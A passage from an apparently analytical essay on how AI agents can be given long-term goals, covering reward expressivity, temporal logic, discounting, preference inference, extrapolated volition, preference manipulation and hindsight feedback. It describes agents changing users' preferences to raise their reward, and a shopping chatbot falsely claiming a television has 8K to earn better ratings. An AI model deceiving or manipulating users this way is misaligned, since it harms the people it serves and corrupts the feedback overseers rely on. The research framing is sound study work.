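If LL and RR were each worth more than both mixed policies, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. A designer can make either "always left" or "always right" the best policy, but cannot express that both are acceptable.

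Abel and colleagues add that no other discount factor or set of transitions would help in this two-state case. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good. Changing LL or RR in one state gives a mixed policy, which goes left in one state and right in the other. So if either LL or RR is not optimal, some mixed policy matches or beats it. If both are optimal, the mixed policies are optimal too.

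The temporal axiom rules out the designer's preferences for the same reason. The designer wants the agent to go in the same direction again after its first step, whether that step was left or right. Whichever continuation the designer prefers by itself, one of these first steps reverses the preference, and no γ(t) from 0 to 1 allows that.

Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For a finite environment that the designer knows exactly, the researchers give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

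A greater problem for long-term ends is the result that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who wants to use one reward for years therefore has to anticipate the conditions the agent will meet.

### Giving the agent a memory

Adding the agent's previous action to the state solves the two-state problem. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its last action. If the environment alternates between the states and the discount factor γ is 0.9, LL and RR each have a value of 9, while LR and RL each have a value of 0. The reward is Markov in the enlarged state but not in the original one.

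*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalises this repair. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states. Specified events move it between them, and its current state determines which rewards the agent can earn. In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine changes state when the agent picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. Reaching the office without coffee earns nothing, and breaking a decoration ends the episode without a reward. The reward depends on the past, but it is Markov once the machine's state is part of the agent's state, so ordinary learning methods apply.

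Temporal logic can express such tasks as formulas. In an example from *DeepDFA* (2026), an agent in a game-like world must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order before reaching a door, and must always avoid lava. *Do It for HER* (2026) describes the same remedy for the missing history, which is to translate the formula into an automaton and add the automaton's state to the environment's state.

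Consider the long-term end "reach A, then never enter B". For the algebra student, A could be solving an unfamiliar problem without help, and B could be going back to copying finished solutions. In linear temporal logic, F means "at some point", G means "from now on", U means "until", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". One way to write the end is

F(A ∧ G ¬B).

This formula is true if the student reaches A at some point and never does B from then on. It forgives a relapse as long as the student later reaches A again and then keeps clear of B for good. A stricter version is

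(¬A) U (A ∧ G ¬B).

Here the ban on B begins the first time the student reaches A, so a single relapse means failure. The English sentence fits both formulas, so a designer has to find out which one the student would endorse.

The stricter formula needs a machine with only three states. The machine begins in "waiting" and moves to "kept" when A occurs. It stays there until B occurs, then moves to "broken" and remains there. If the end also has a deadline, the specification has to include time. *About Time* (2025) introduces timed reward machines, which let a designer penalize the agent for delay at rates that depend on the machine's state.

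A finite machine can require ten solved problems by using a state for each, but it cannot count without limit, so it cannot check whether successes outnumber failures over an unlimited run. For deliberated ends, detecting the events is usually a bigger obstacle. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume a labelling function that determines at each step whether an event such as A has occurred. In an office grid, the agent's location is enough to determine this. But somebody has to test whether the student can solve a problem unaided, and that test may not be possible until months later.

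### The discount changes the end

Nobody can confirm from a finite run that B will never happen, so a designer has to reward the agent along the way. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in "kept", and the agent can choose between two routes. The quick route reaches A on the first step, but each later step carries a 1 per cent chance of B. The slow route reaches A on the twentieth step and never leads to B.

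| | Quick route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of achieving the end | 0 | 1 |
| Expected return with γ = 0.9 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Expected return with γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 82.6 |
| Long-run average reward per step | 0 | 1 |

On the quick route, B is certain to happen eventually. An agent with γ below about 0.98 still takes this route, because discounting puts most of the weight on the early steps, before B is likely. The reward machine is identical in every row, so a designer who writes the logic correctly can still get the wrong behaviour by choosing the wrong discount.

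Maximizing average reward leads to the right route here. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a designer can translate any temporal-logic objective of this kind into average reward without changing which policies are best, provided the rewards come from a reward machine, which has memory. Without memory, the translation is impossible in general. The paper's guarantee that an agent will learn such an objective holds only in the limit of unlimited experience.

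### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed γ for each step of delay. It is time-consistent, meaning that the passage of time alone never changes a preference between two dated rewards. A reward due in D days has weight γᴰ and one due a day later has weight γᴰ⁺¹, so the second weight is always γ times the first, however far away both rewards are. An agent choosing between a reward of 100 on one day and 110 on the next will wait if γ is above 100/110, or about 0.909, whether the choice concerns tomorrow or next year.

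Hyperbolic discounting lacks this property. Its usual formula values an amount A after a delay of D as

A/(1 + kD),

where k controls how steeply value falls. With a k of 0.2 per day, the same pair of rewards produces opposite choices.

| Choice | Value of 100 | Value of 110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 today or 110 tomorrow | 100 | 91.7 | 100 |
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days | 14.3 | 15.3 | 110 |

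A person with these preferences plans to wait for the 110 while the 100 is more than five days away, is indifferent at exactly five days, and prefers the 100 after that, although only the date has changed. Such preferences break the temporal axiom, because adding enough empty days before both rewards reverses which one the person prefers. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar reversal, but their theorem does not cover hyperbolic discounting.

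These reversals complicate learning from human choices. A month before an exam, a student may want a tutor that makes them practise, but when they sit down to study, they may prefer the finished solution. A reward with a fixed γ cannot reproduce both choices, so developers have to decide which one to use.

A designer can keep the hyperbolic weights and still avoid the reversal by always measuring delay from the same starting date. The daily discount factor then depends on the date. With k at 0.2, the factor is 1/1.2, or 0.83, for the first day and 7/7.2, or 0.97, between days 30 and 31. On day 30, the agent compares 100 with 110 × 0.97, or about 107, and waits as planned. Since each factor is between 0 and 1, this fits the temporal axiom once the date is part of the state. But preferences at the starting date then override all later ones, and there is no mathematical reason to choose that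 date.

### Average reward and undiscounted episodes

A designer can also do without a discount factor by maximising either the long-run average reward or the total reward over an episode of fixed length. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 0.1 at every later step. With exponential discounting, the exchange is worthwhile if 0.1γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 1, which again means a γ above about 0.909. In an undiscounted episode, it is worthwhile if more than ten steps remain. Under average reward, it is always worthwhile, even if the agent must give up a million units, because a one-time loss has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps.

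This makes average reward a good criterion for ends that are lasting conditions, such as staying healthy, but a poor one for ends that people achieve once. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 ten steps later, both options have an average of 0. Bowling and colleagues avoid such ties by ranking one policy above another if its running total is eventually higher and stays higher. That rule agrees with the average whenever the averages differ, and it also favours the 3 over the 1. Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that average reward is harder to compute than discounted reward.

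The length of an undiscounted episode sets its horizon. If the episode has 100 steps, the hundredth reward counts as much as the first, and anything later doesn't count. An agent that knows the step number will make the investment at step 50 but refuse it at step 95. If a tutoring company treats each conversation as an episode, the student's progress next month doesn't count unless somebody estimates it and includes it in the conversation's reward.

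The end of the episode also has to stay fixed. A planner that always looks exactly 30 days ahead can reverse its choices, much as a hyperbolic discounter does. Today it counts a reward of 100 due in 30 days but not a reward of 110 due in 31, so it chooses the 100. Tomorrow both rewards fall within the 30 days, and it switches to the 110.

### Two reasons for choosing γ

In the theorem by Bowling and colleagues, the discount γ represents what matters, and the designer derives it from preferences. In practice, developers often choose a lower γ because it makes learning easier.

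Value iteration, a standard method for calculating values, starts with a guess for every state. In each round, it replaces each guess with the best available sum of the next reward and γ times the current guess for the following state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting that error to 1 per cent of its original size takes up to 44 rounds when γ is 0.9, 459 when it is 0.99 and 4,603 when it is 0.999. A high γ also makes learning from experience harder, because it gives more weight to distant rewards, which depend on many chance events between the action and the outcome.

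A developer may therefore train with a γ of 0.85 as a computational shortcut, while caring just as much about rewards ten steps away as about immediate ones. As in the earlier example, the resulting agent will take the reward of 1 and give up the later reward of 3, even though the developer would have waited. The agent behaves the same as it would if the developer had chosen that γ because they valued later rewards less.

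Developers can limit this confusion by stating the intended horizon separately from the training discount and scoring the finished agent over that horizon without the discount. A published γ is weak evidence of what a company values, because the company may have chosen a low γ only to reduce the cost of training.

### Ends that resist a single scale

All of these criteria add up a single number, and some researchers doubt that one number is enough. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) cites a 2022 argument by Vamplew and colleagues that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. With a single total, enough punctuality can always make up for some danger.

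One reply is to give safety strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise this as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a catastrophe, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without one. Continuity then fails, because no chance of catastrophe is low enough to be balanced by an ordinary benefit. They build on a 1954 theorem by Hausner to show that preferences can satisfy the remaining axioms if the reward is a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares expected safety first and considers performance only when safety is equal.

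Giving safety strict priority may be too strict for most real decisions. Every taxi journey carries some risk, and two routes are almost never equally risky. A taxi that followed the rule would accept any delay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, and would stay parked if it could. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier method that makes the rule usable by allowing each objective some slack, so that the taxi can accept a small loss of safety for better performance. The designer then has to decide how much slack to allow, which is close to the trade-off that strict priority was supposed to avoid.

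A second reply is to maximise one reward while keeping another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that this can violate independence. Suppose a normal ride scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, a reckless ride scores 3 and −1, and a very careful ride scores 0 and 1. The taxi must maximise expected speed while keeping expected safety at 0 or above. If it has to choose between a normal and a reckless ride, it drives normally. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether it faces that choice or has to drive very carefully. Planning to drive recklessly after heads gives an expected safety of 0 and a higher expected speed than planning to drive normally, so after heads the taxi drives recklessly because it would have driven carefully after tails.

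Designers gain expressive power in return for such oddities. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including sets that no single reward can express. In the two-state example, if the agent spends half its time in each state, one component could give 1 for going left in state 1 and −1 for going left in state 2, and the other could give the reverse. LL and RR then average 0 on both components, while each mixed policy has a negative average on one. Requiring both averages to be at least 0 leaves exactly the two acceptable policies and needs no memory.

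*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that people have no common measure for them, and that utility functions ignore this possibility. Someone who is indifferent between two careers would choose whichever one came with a small bonus, but someone who cannot compare them may remain just as undecided after the bonus. Strict priorities do not solve this problem, because the theorem behind them still assumes completeness, which means that a person can rank every pair of lotteries.

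Bowling and colleagues answer the related complaint that people often choose irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A student who gives in and copies a solution may still have a goal that satisfies all five axioms. This answer works for lapses, but it does not supply a ranking where the person has none. A defender of scalar rewards can argue that an agent has to do something and that whatever it does will amount to a ranking, but an agent can also present the options and leave the choice to the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences as partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, or as ranges of utility instead of exact values.

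A group can lack a consistent ranking even when each member has one. Suppose three people rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains why no scalar reward fits such pooled choices. The reward differences A minus B, B minus C, and C minus A must add up to zero, but matching the majorities would require all three to be positive. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons would give the answers the same score. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that people were indifferent, although each of the three had a clear favourite.

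A single scale may be adequate for the algebra student, since most students can weigh a slower evening against a better result in the spring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks and for contexts in which people are willing to make such comparisons, but they reject it as a general method. A tutor that also influenced whether the student gave up music for mathematics would soon go beyond those accepted uses.

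## Whose considered judgment defines the long-term end, and how can it be found?

Someone has to find out what the algebra student wants by the spring before developers can write it down. The student's habit of copying solutions suggests one goal, and their answers to a questionnaire may suggest another. The student might reject both if they were better informed. Researchers have tried to infer considered goals from what people do, from what they say after reflection, and from predictions of what they would want if they knew more. All three methods require assuming that some of a person's judgments carry more authority than others.

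### Inferring goals from lapses

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. These methods usually assume that people choose well apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) argues that many human errors are systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake repeatedly, and a method that treats all errors as random will infer that they want to smoke.

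Their model allows for hyperbolic discounting and distinguishes two kinds of planner. A naive planner assumes their future self will rank the options as they do now. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that their future self will be more tempted by whatever is close by.

In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose k, the steepness in the hyperbolic formula, is 1 per minute, a donut is worth 10 and a café meal is worth 18. The donut shop is four minutes from Alice's home, and the café is two minutes further on.

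| Alice's position | Value of the donut | Value of the café meal | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 10/5 = 2.0 | 18/7 = 2.6 | café |
| One minute from the donut shop | 10/2 = 5.0 | 18/4 = 4.5 | donut |

With these distances, a naive planner sets out for the café and then gives in to the donut only if the café meal is worth between 14 and 30. Below 14, they never set out for the café, and above 30, they walk past the donut shop. An observer who assumes that Alice is naive will therefore infer that she values the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut when she is near it. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. If a seven-minute route to the café avoids the donut shop, she takes it, because the meal's discounted value is then 18/8, or 2.25, compared with 2.0 for going straight to the donut shop.

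Other assumptions about Alice lead to different goals. If she plans well apart from random errors, she probably prefers donuts and took an odd route by chance. In the version by Evans and colleagues, a second branch of the donut shop is closer to her home, so another explanation is that she prefers donuts but doesn't know the closer branch is open. An assistant that accepted either explanation would direct her to the nearest donut shop. One that considered her naive would plan a route like Beth's.

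Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants saw evidence that the agent preferred the café and then rated temptation as the best explanation of the lapse. In another, participants saw no such evidence and did not know whether the agent was well informed, and they more often explained the behaviour by a false belief or a simple preference. In a third, an agent chose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 participants agreed.

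The reported margin of error on that 54 per cent was 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The experiments also measured agreement with onlookers, who could be wrong about what Alice would endorse on reflection. The researchers call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Online platforms make similar inferences from much more data. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

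Their model divides a user into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees a series of posts or videos. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
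- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which the researchers call moreishness.

If the user visits the platform, the expected results are:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items system 2 wants. The second covers the extra items the user consumes after system 2 wants to stop, each of which takes time worth W. System 2 foresees both and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. The table shows four cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

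| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.8 | 0.85 | none, the user stays away | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the user gains a benefit of 10 in one and nothing in the other. A company that measured only session length could not tell them apart, even if it cared only about its users' welfare. As it made the content harder to stop watching, it would see engagement rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

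Moreishness is not always harmful, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. Suppose p rises from 0 and v rises from 2 by the same amount. The net benefit then increases from 5 to about 6.5 when p reaches 0.55, and falls to 0 when p is about 0.9, while session length grows throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise companies to use data besides engagement to learn what kind of content they have.

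The model shows that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. It assumes that users can accurately predict the benefit of a visit, although people who regret their evenings online may have misjudged it. It also stipulates that system 2 is right. A person whose system 2 never stops working might be better off if system 1 sometimes overrode it.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

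Evans et al. and Kleinberg et al. both had to decide in advance which behaviour counts as a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can replace that decision. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner P, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, P(R), and has to infer both R and P from it.

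Suppose a student copies the finished solution every evening. At least four explanations fit perfectly.

| Assumed goal | Assumed way of choosing |
|---|---|
| Having finished solutions | Picks the best option |
| Learning algebra | Gives in to temptation |
| Avoiding finished solutions | Picks the worst option |
| None | Copies whatever the goal |

Watching the student in more situations does not help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows what the student would do in every possible situation. Drawing on work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that an assistant that assumes nothing about the planner cannot rule out a loss at least half the size of the worst possible one.

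Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few extra instructions that apply the planner to the reward will turn any correct pair into a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a short program can turn a complete description of the behaviour into the first explanation in the table, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the student does and 0 to everything else. Absurd explanations like this are therefore among the simplest.

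Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. If planner P and reward R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before using it. This second explanation is only slightly longer, but an assistant that chose it would work against everything the person wanted.

These results hold for any programming language that can briefly express the few operations involved. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, because a sensible account has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways a person's offers for chocolate and for wine. The argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, since the problem of opposite goals remains without it.

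People nonetheless infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Developers can build in such assumptions, as Evans and colleagues did by treating a steep preference for nearby rewards as a bias. The inference may then work well, but the developers have already partly decided whose judgment counts. A similar difficulty arises when developers try to infer an AI agent's own choice criterion from its behaviour.

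### Asking people after they reflect

Asking people what they want still requires assuming that their answers are sincere and considered, because a statement is also behaviour. That assumption is often reasonable, and a student who explains that they copied because they were tired provides information that the copying alone does not.

Reflection may change an answer without making it final. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about a puzzle involving gambles and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds about what was rational. Schuman and Ludwig found that even the order of questions affected how people described their own values.

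In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect people's reflections in a more structured way. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. It asked participants what they thought was important to pay attention to in the situation, and summarised each answer as a value. Participants then compared pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a network called a moral graph, in which the values that people saw as wiser rank highest.

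About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked wisest. In the abortion case, values from women who had sought such advice themselves often ranked highest, though nobody had named them as experts. These results make it plausible that people who disagree about conclusions can agree on which reasons are better. But the participants did not judge the long-term effects of an AI that followed the graph, and a chatbot that interviews people can influence what they say.

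### Extrapolating what people would want

Interviews can't reveal some ends because people don't yet know enough to form a view. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky calls having box B his volition, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

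Yudkowsky extends this idea to the whole of humanity. His proposal is for an extremely capable AI to act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. He describes three ways in which such a prediction can become unreliable:

- Spread is uncertainty about what the person would want.
- Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.
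- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and agreement depends on how strong and consistent those wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong and consistent wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent. Preventing something should require less agreement than bringing something about. If the predictions are too chaotic, the system should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, still requires most people's extrapolated wishes to agree, and reserves the proposal for developers who are extremely confident they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

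Christiano's *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012) turns a similar idea into a mathematical definition. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure that would determine the goal, rather than the goal itself. Christiano imagines a person in a simulated environment with vast computing power and as much time as they need. After reflecting, the person writes down a utility function, and the AI's objective is to maximise whatever function they would write. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI reasons about its likely result, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to calculate.

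Both proposals depend on the idealised person having a definite view. Carlsmith (2021) questions this in *On the limits of idealized values*, which examines idealising subjectivism, the theory that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He identifies three problems with the theory: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Indeterminacy arises because there are many ways to idealise someone. Suppose one version of the algebra student first spends ten years studying mathematics, and another first spends ten years studying music. Each may become devoted to their first subject and remain so after learning everything the other knows. Both are well informed and thoughtful, so "what the student would want with full information" has no single answer. The gap can be much wider. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer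 who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist curious about the behaviour of large mathematical grids.

Yudkowsky's proposal already includes one reply, which is that the AI should treat divergence among a person's possible futures as spread and leave the options open until the person decides. In the student's case, it could protect the chance to pursue either subject without favouring one. This is a sound answer when options are easy to preserve, but a student with one free evening a week cannot keep both subjects open for long.

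Another reply, which Yudkowsky also includes, is to let people choose how to idealise themselves, but this raises the circularity problem. If the present student chooses the procedure, the choice may rest on the ignorance the procedure was meant to correct. If an idealised student chooses it, somebody must already have selected a procedure to produce that student. Christiano's definition avoids the regress by fixing the person, the starting point and the environment, but a different starting point might lead to a different utility function.

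Carlsmith still gives idealisation a limited role. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as Fred does, and they can decide how much weight to give to what a wiser version of themselves might think. But they cannot wait for an idealised self to settle every question, because some of the answer depends on who they choose to become. This suggests that an assistant should treat extrapolation as advice. The assistant can tell the student what each path would probably lead them to care about, but the student has to choose.

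### When the agent can change the person

A tutor, a recommender system or a companion chatbot can change a person's goals. The discussion so far has treated those goals as hard to find but independent of the agent looking for them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to include the agent's influence. In the extended model, the person has a cognitive state, written θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

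Adding a record of the past to the agent's state solved some of the problems in the previous section, but it would not solve this one. An agent that knows the person's θ at every moment still needs to be told which θ its actions should be judged by.

The researchers illustrate this with Bob, who would prefer never to see conspiracy theories. If the agent shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. If it does nothing, he returns to his original views. The original Bob assigns −100 to each step on which the agent shows him a conspiracy theory, and the influenced Bob assigns 100. To complete the example, suppose both assign 0 to doing nothing and the agent acts for four steps, starting with the original Bob.

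| Objective | Who judges each step | Always showing | Never showing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | 200 | 0 | Always show |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 400 | 0 | Always show |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −400 | 0 | Never show |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the agent | −400 | 0 | Never show |

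Under real-time reward, the first step gives −100 and each of the next three gives 100. The total from influencing Bob is zero after two steps and positive after three, so an agent that plans further ahead has a stronger reason to change him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a class of simple environments. An agent maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will permanently change a person's preferences if their average reward would be higher after the change than it could be without one.

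Final reward gives the agent even more reason to influence Bob, because the original Bob's objections do not count at all. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They compare recommender systems trained on engagement to real-time reward.

Initial reward has two faults, though it seems safest in the table. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. It can also push people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences persuades him to become one and keeps him at it, even though the later Derek rates every step −10. Natural shifts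 would let Bob outgrow his starting views but would not protect Derek, because his ambition would have lasted without the assistant.

The paper compares four more objectives. One makes the agent myopic. A myopic agent would leave the original Bob alone, but it might still show clickbait, which pleases people now and loses their trust later. A second maximises real-time reward while forbidding any change in how the person's preferences would have developed. This rules out manipulation, but also good teaching and therapy. A third, privileged reward, applies the standard of one chosen θ throughout, such as the person's idealised self, so the problem of choosing θ remains.

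The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every θ the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that it could not improve for one θ without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. A tutor could satisfy the rule if both the present student and the more capable future student approved of the lessons. But the rule could forbid the lessons if the student could reach even one state of mind in which they resented algebra.

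None of these objectives works well in every example, and the mathematics alone cannot determine which one is right. The same numbers could describe a Bob who dreads going to a choir but would love it after the first rehearsal, and many people would want the agent to encourage him. The examples are deliberately simple and give little evidence of how often real systems change people in these ways. But they show that "satisfy the person's preferences" is an incomplete instruction whenever the agent can affect those preferences. For example, a tutor could follow it by teaching the student algebra or by persuading them that algebra doesn't matter.

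### Paternalism, consent and the right to override

An agent that serves someone's reflective ends will sometimes have a reason to act against their request. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists ways to help Fred that interfere to different degrees. A helper could leave the decision with Fred by advising him to ask for box B or by opening both boxes so that he can look. It could instead override his decision by handing him box B, or destroy box A so that only box B is left. It could also secretly move the diamond into box A, which would give Fred both what he asked for and what he wanted, but he would never learn that someone had intervened.

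Yudkowsky holds that one person should act on another's presumed wishes only in ways the other would readily accept after hearing the explanation. If the other person has heard the argument and still disagrees, their decision stands. His reasons are that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too inclined to interfere for someone else's good. He does not apply the rule unchanged to an extremely powerful AI. He thinks a genie that warned someone a wish was deadly and then granted it would not be helping them. But today's AI tutors and chatbots also predict people's considered wishes unreliably, so the rule for people seems the better guide for these systems.

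*Position* reaches a similar view in proposing an optional mode that serves long-term well-being. The assistant should state its objectives and justify any disagreement, and the user should be able to overrule it. The paper also argues for restraint because heavy-handed guidance can make people resist the advice or stop using the assistant.

A tutoring agent that never shows a finished solution enforces the student's own judgment if the student chose that rule, but the company's judgment if the company imposed it. Even a student who chose the rule in September may object to it later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override her present wish, while obeying would make her earlier commitment worthless. Giving users an immediate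 right to override always favours their present wishes, even when those wishes come from temptation.

A delayed right to override is a possible compromise. In the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, a person prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers the 110 if the 100 is more than five days away. Suppose they have asked an assistant to hold out for the 110, and can cancel this rule with six days' notice. Cancelling would affect only choices at least six days away, too late to get today's 100, and for those choices they still prefer to wait. Someone whose considered view had changed could cancel the rule and get their way within a week. The delay would be wrong for urgent needs, and someone has to choose its length, preferably the user before temptation arises.

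Consent is also weaker evidence when the agent has helped to produce it. The influenced Bob would agree to see more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people again at regular intervals may not correct this, because someone whose preferences the agent has already changed may ask for more of the same. A company therefore needs to obtain consent before the influence begins and later check whether people would still have given it had they known how they would change.

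A user also cannot consent on behalf of others. Someone who asks for encouragement after a quarrel may be content with a chatbot that always takes their side, but the other person has no say. *Position* therefore proposes constraints on harm to other people as well as measures of the user's own well-being. A user's right to override the assistant's advice about their own life does not settle how much weight the assistant should give to other people's interests.

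## Does it help to collect feedback after the consequences are known?

Suppose developers know that a student wants to solve algebra problems alone by the spring. Someone who rates a tutor's answer tonight still has to guess whether it will help, and the answer itself can sway that guess. Hindsight feedback avoids the guess because people give it after seeing what followed. It worked well in experiments with shopping assistants, but it is harder to use when the consequences take months to appear. Developers then need a substitute measure, and an agent trained on it may learn to raise that measure without improving the outcome.

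### Judging advice after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The method shows evaluators simulated consequences, because exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be costly and ethically doubtful. In the main test, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.

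1. The customer tells the chatbot what they need, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks about three options.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. A world model simulates what happens next. In the shop, it reveals whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
4. An evaluator compares this visit with a visit to another shop's chatbot and picks the more satisfactory one.
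5. The developers train the chatbot on these choices, using the same algorithms as ordinary RLHF.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to predict how the purchase will turn out.

Liang and colleagues express the difference as two values. A user's utility is the discounted sum of the rewards they receive after the conversation, when they act on what they have heard. Let EU(s, z) be the expected utility when the true state of the world is s and the user's state of mind is z. Then

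foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w).

Here b is what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and P is the world model's forecast, based on information w that excludes the conversation. The user's state of mind z appears in both values because it determines what the user buys. In the foresight value, z also determines how good the user expects the purchase to be, so the chatbot can increase that value by raising the user's hopes.

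The paper scores a purchase at −1 if it lacks the required feature, and leaving without a purchase at 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. In one test case, no television had 8K resolution. Suppose the chatbot claims that the cheapest one has it, and the customer is 90 per cent sure the claim is true.

| Chatbot's reply | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
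|---|---|---|---|
| "The cheapest one has 8K" (false) | buys it | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −1 |
| "None of them has 8K" (true) | leaves | 0 | 0 |

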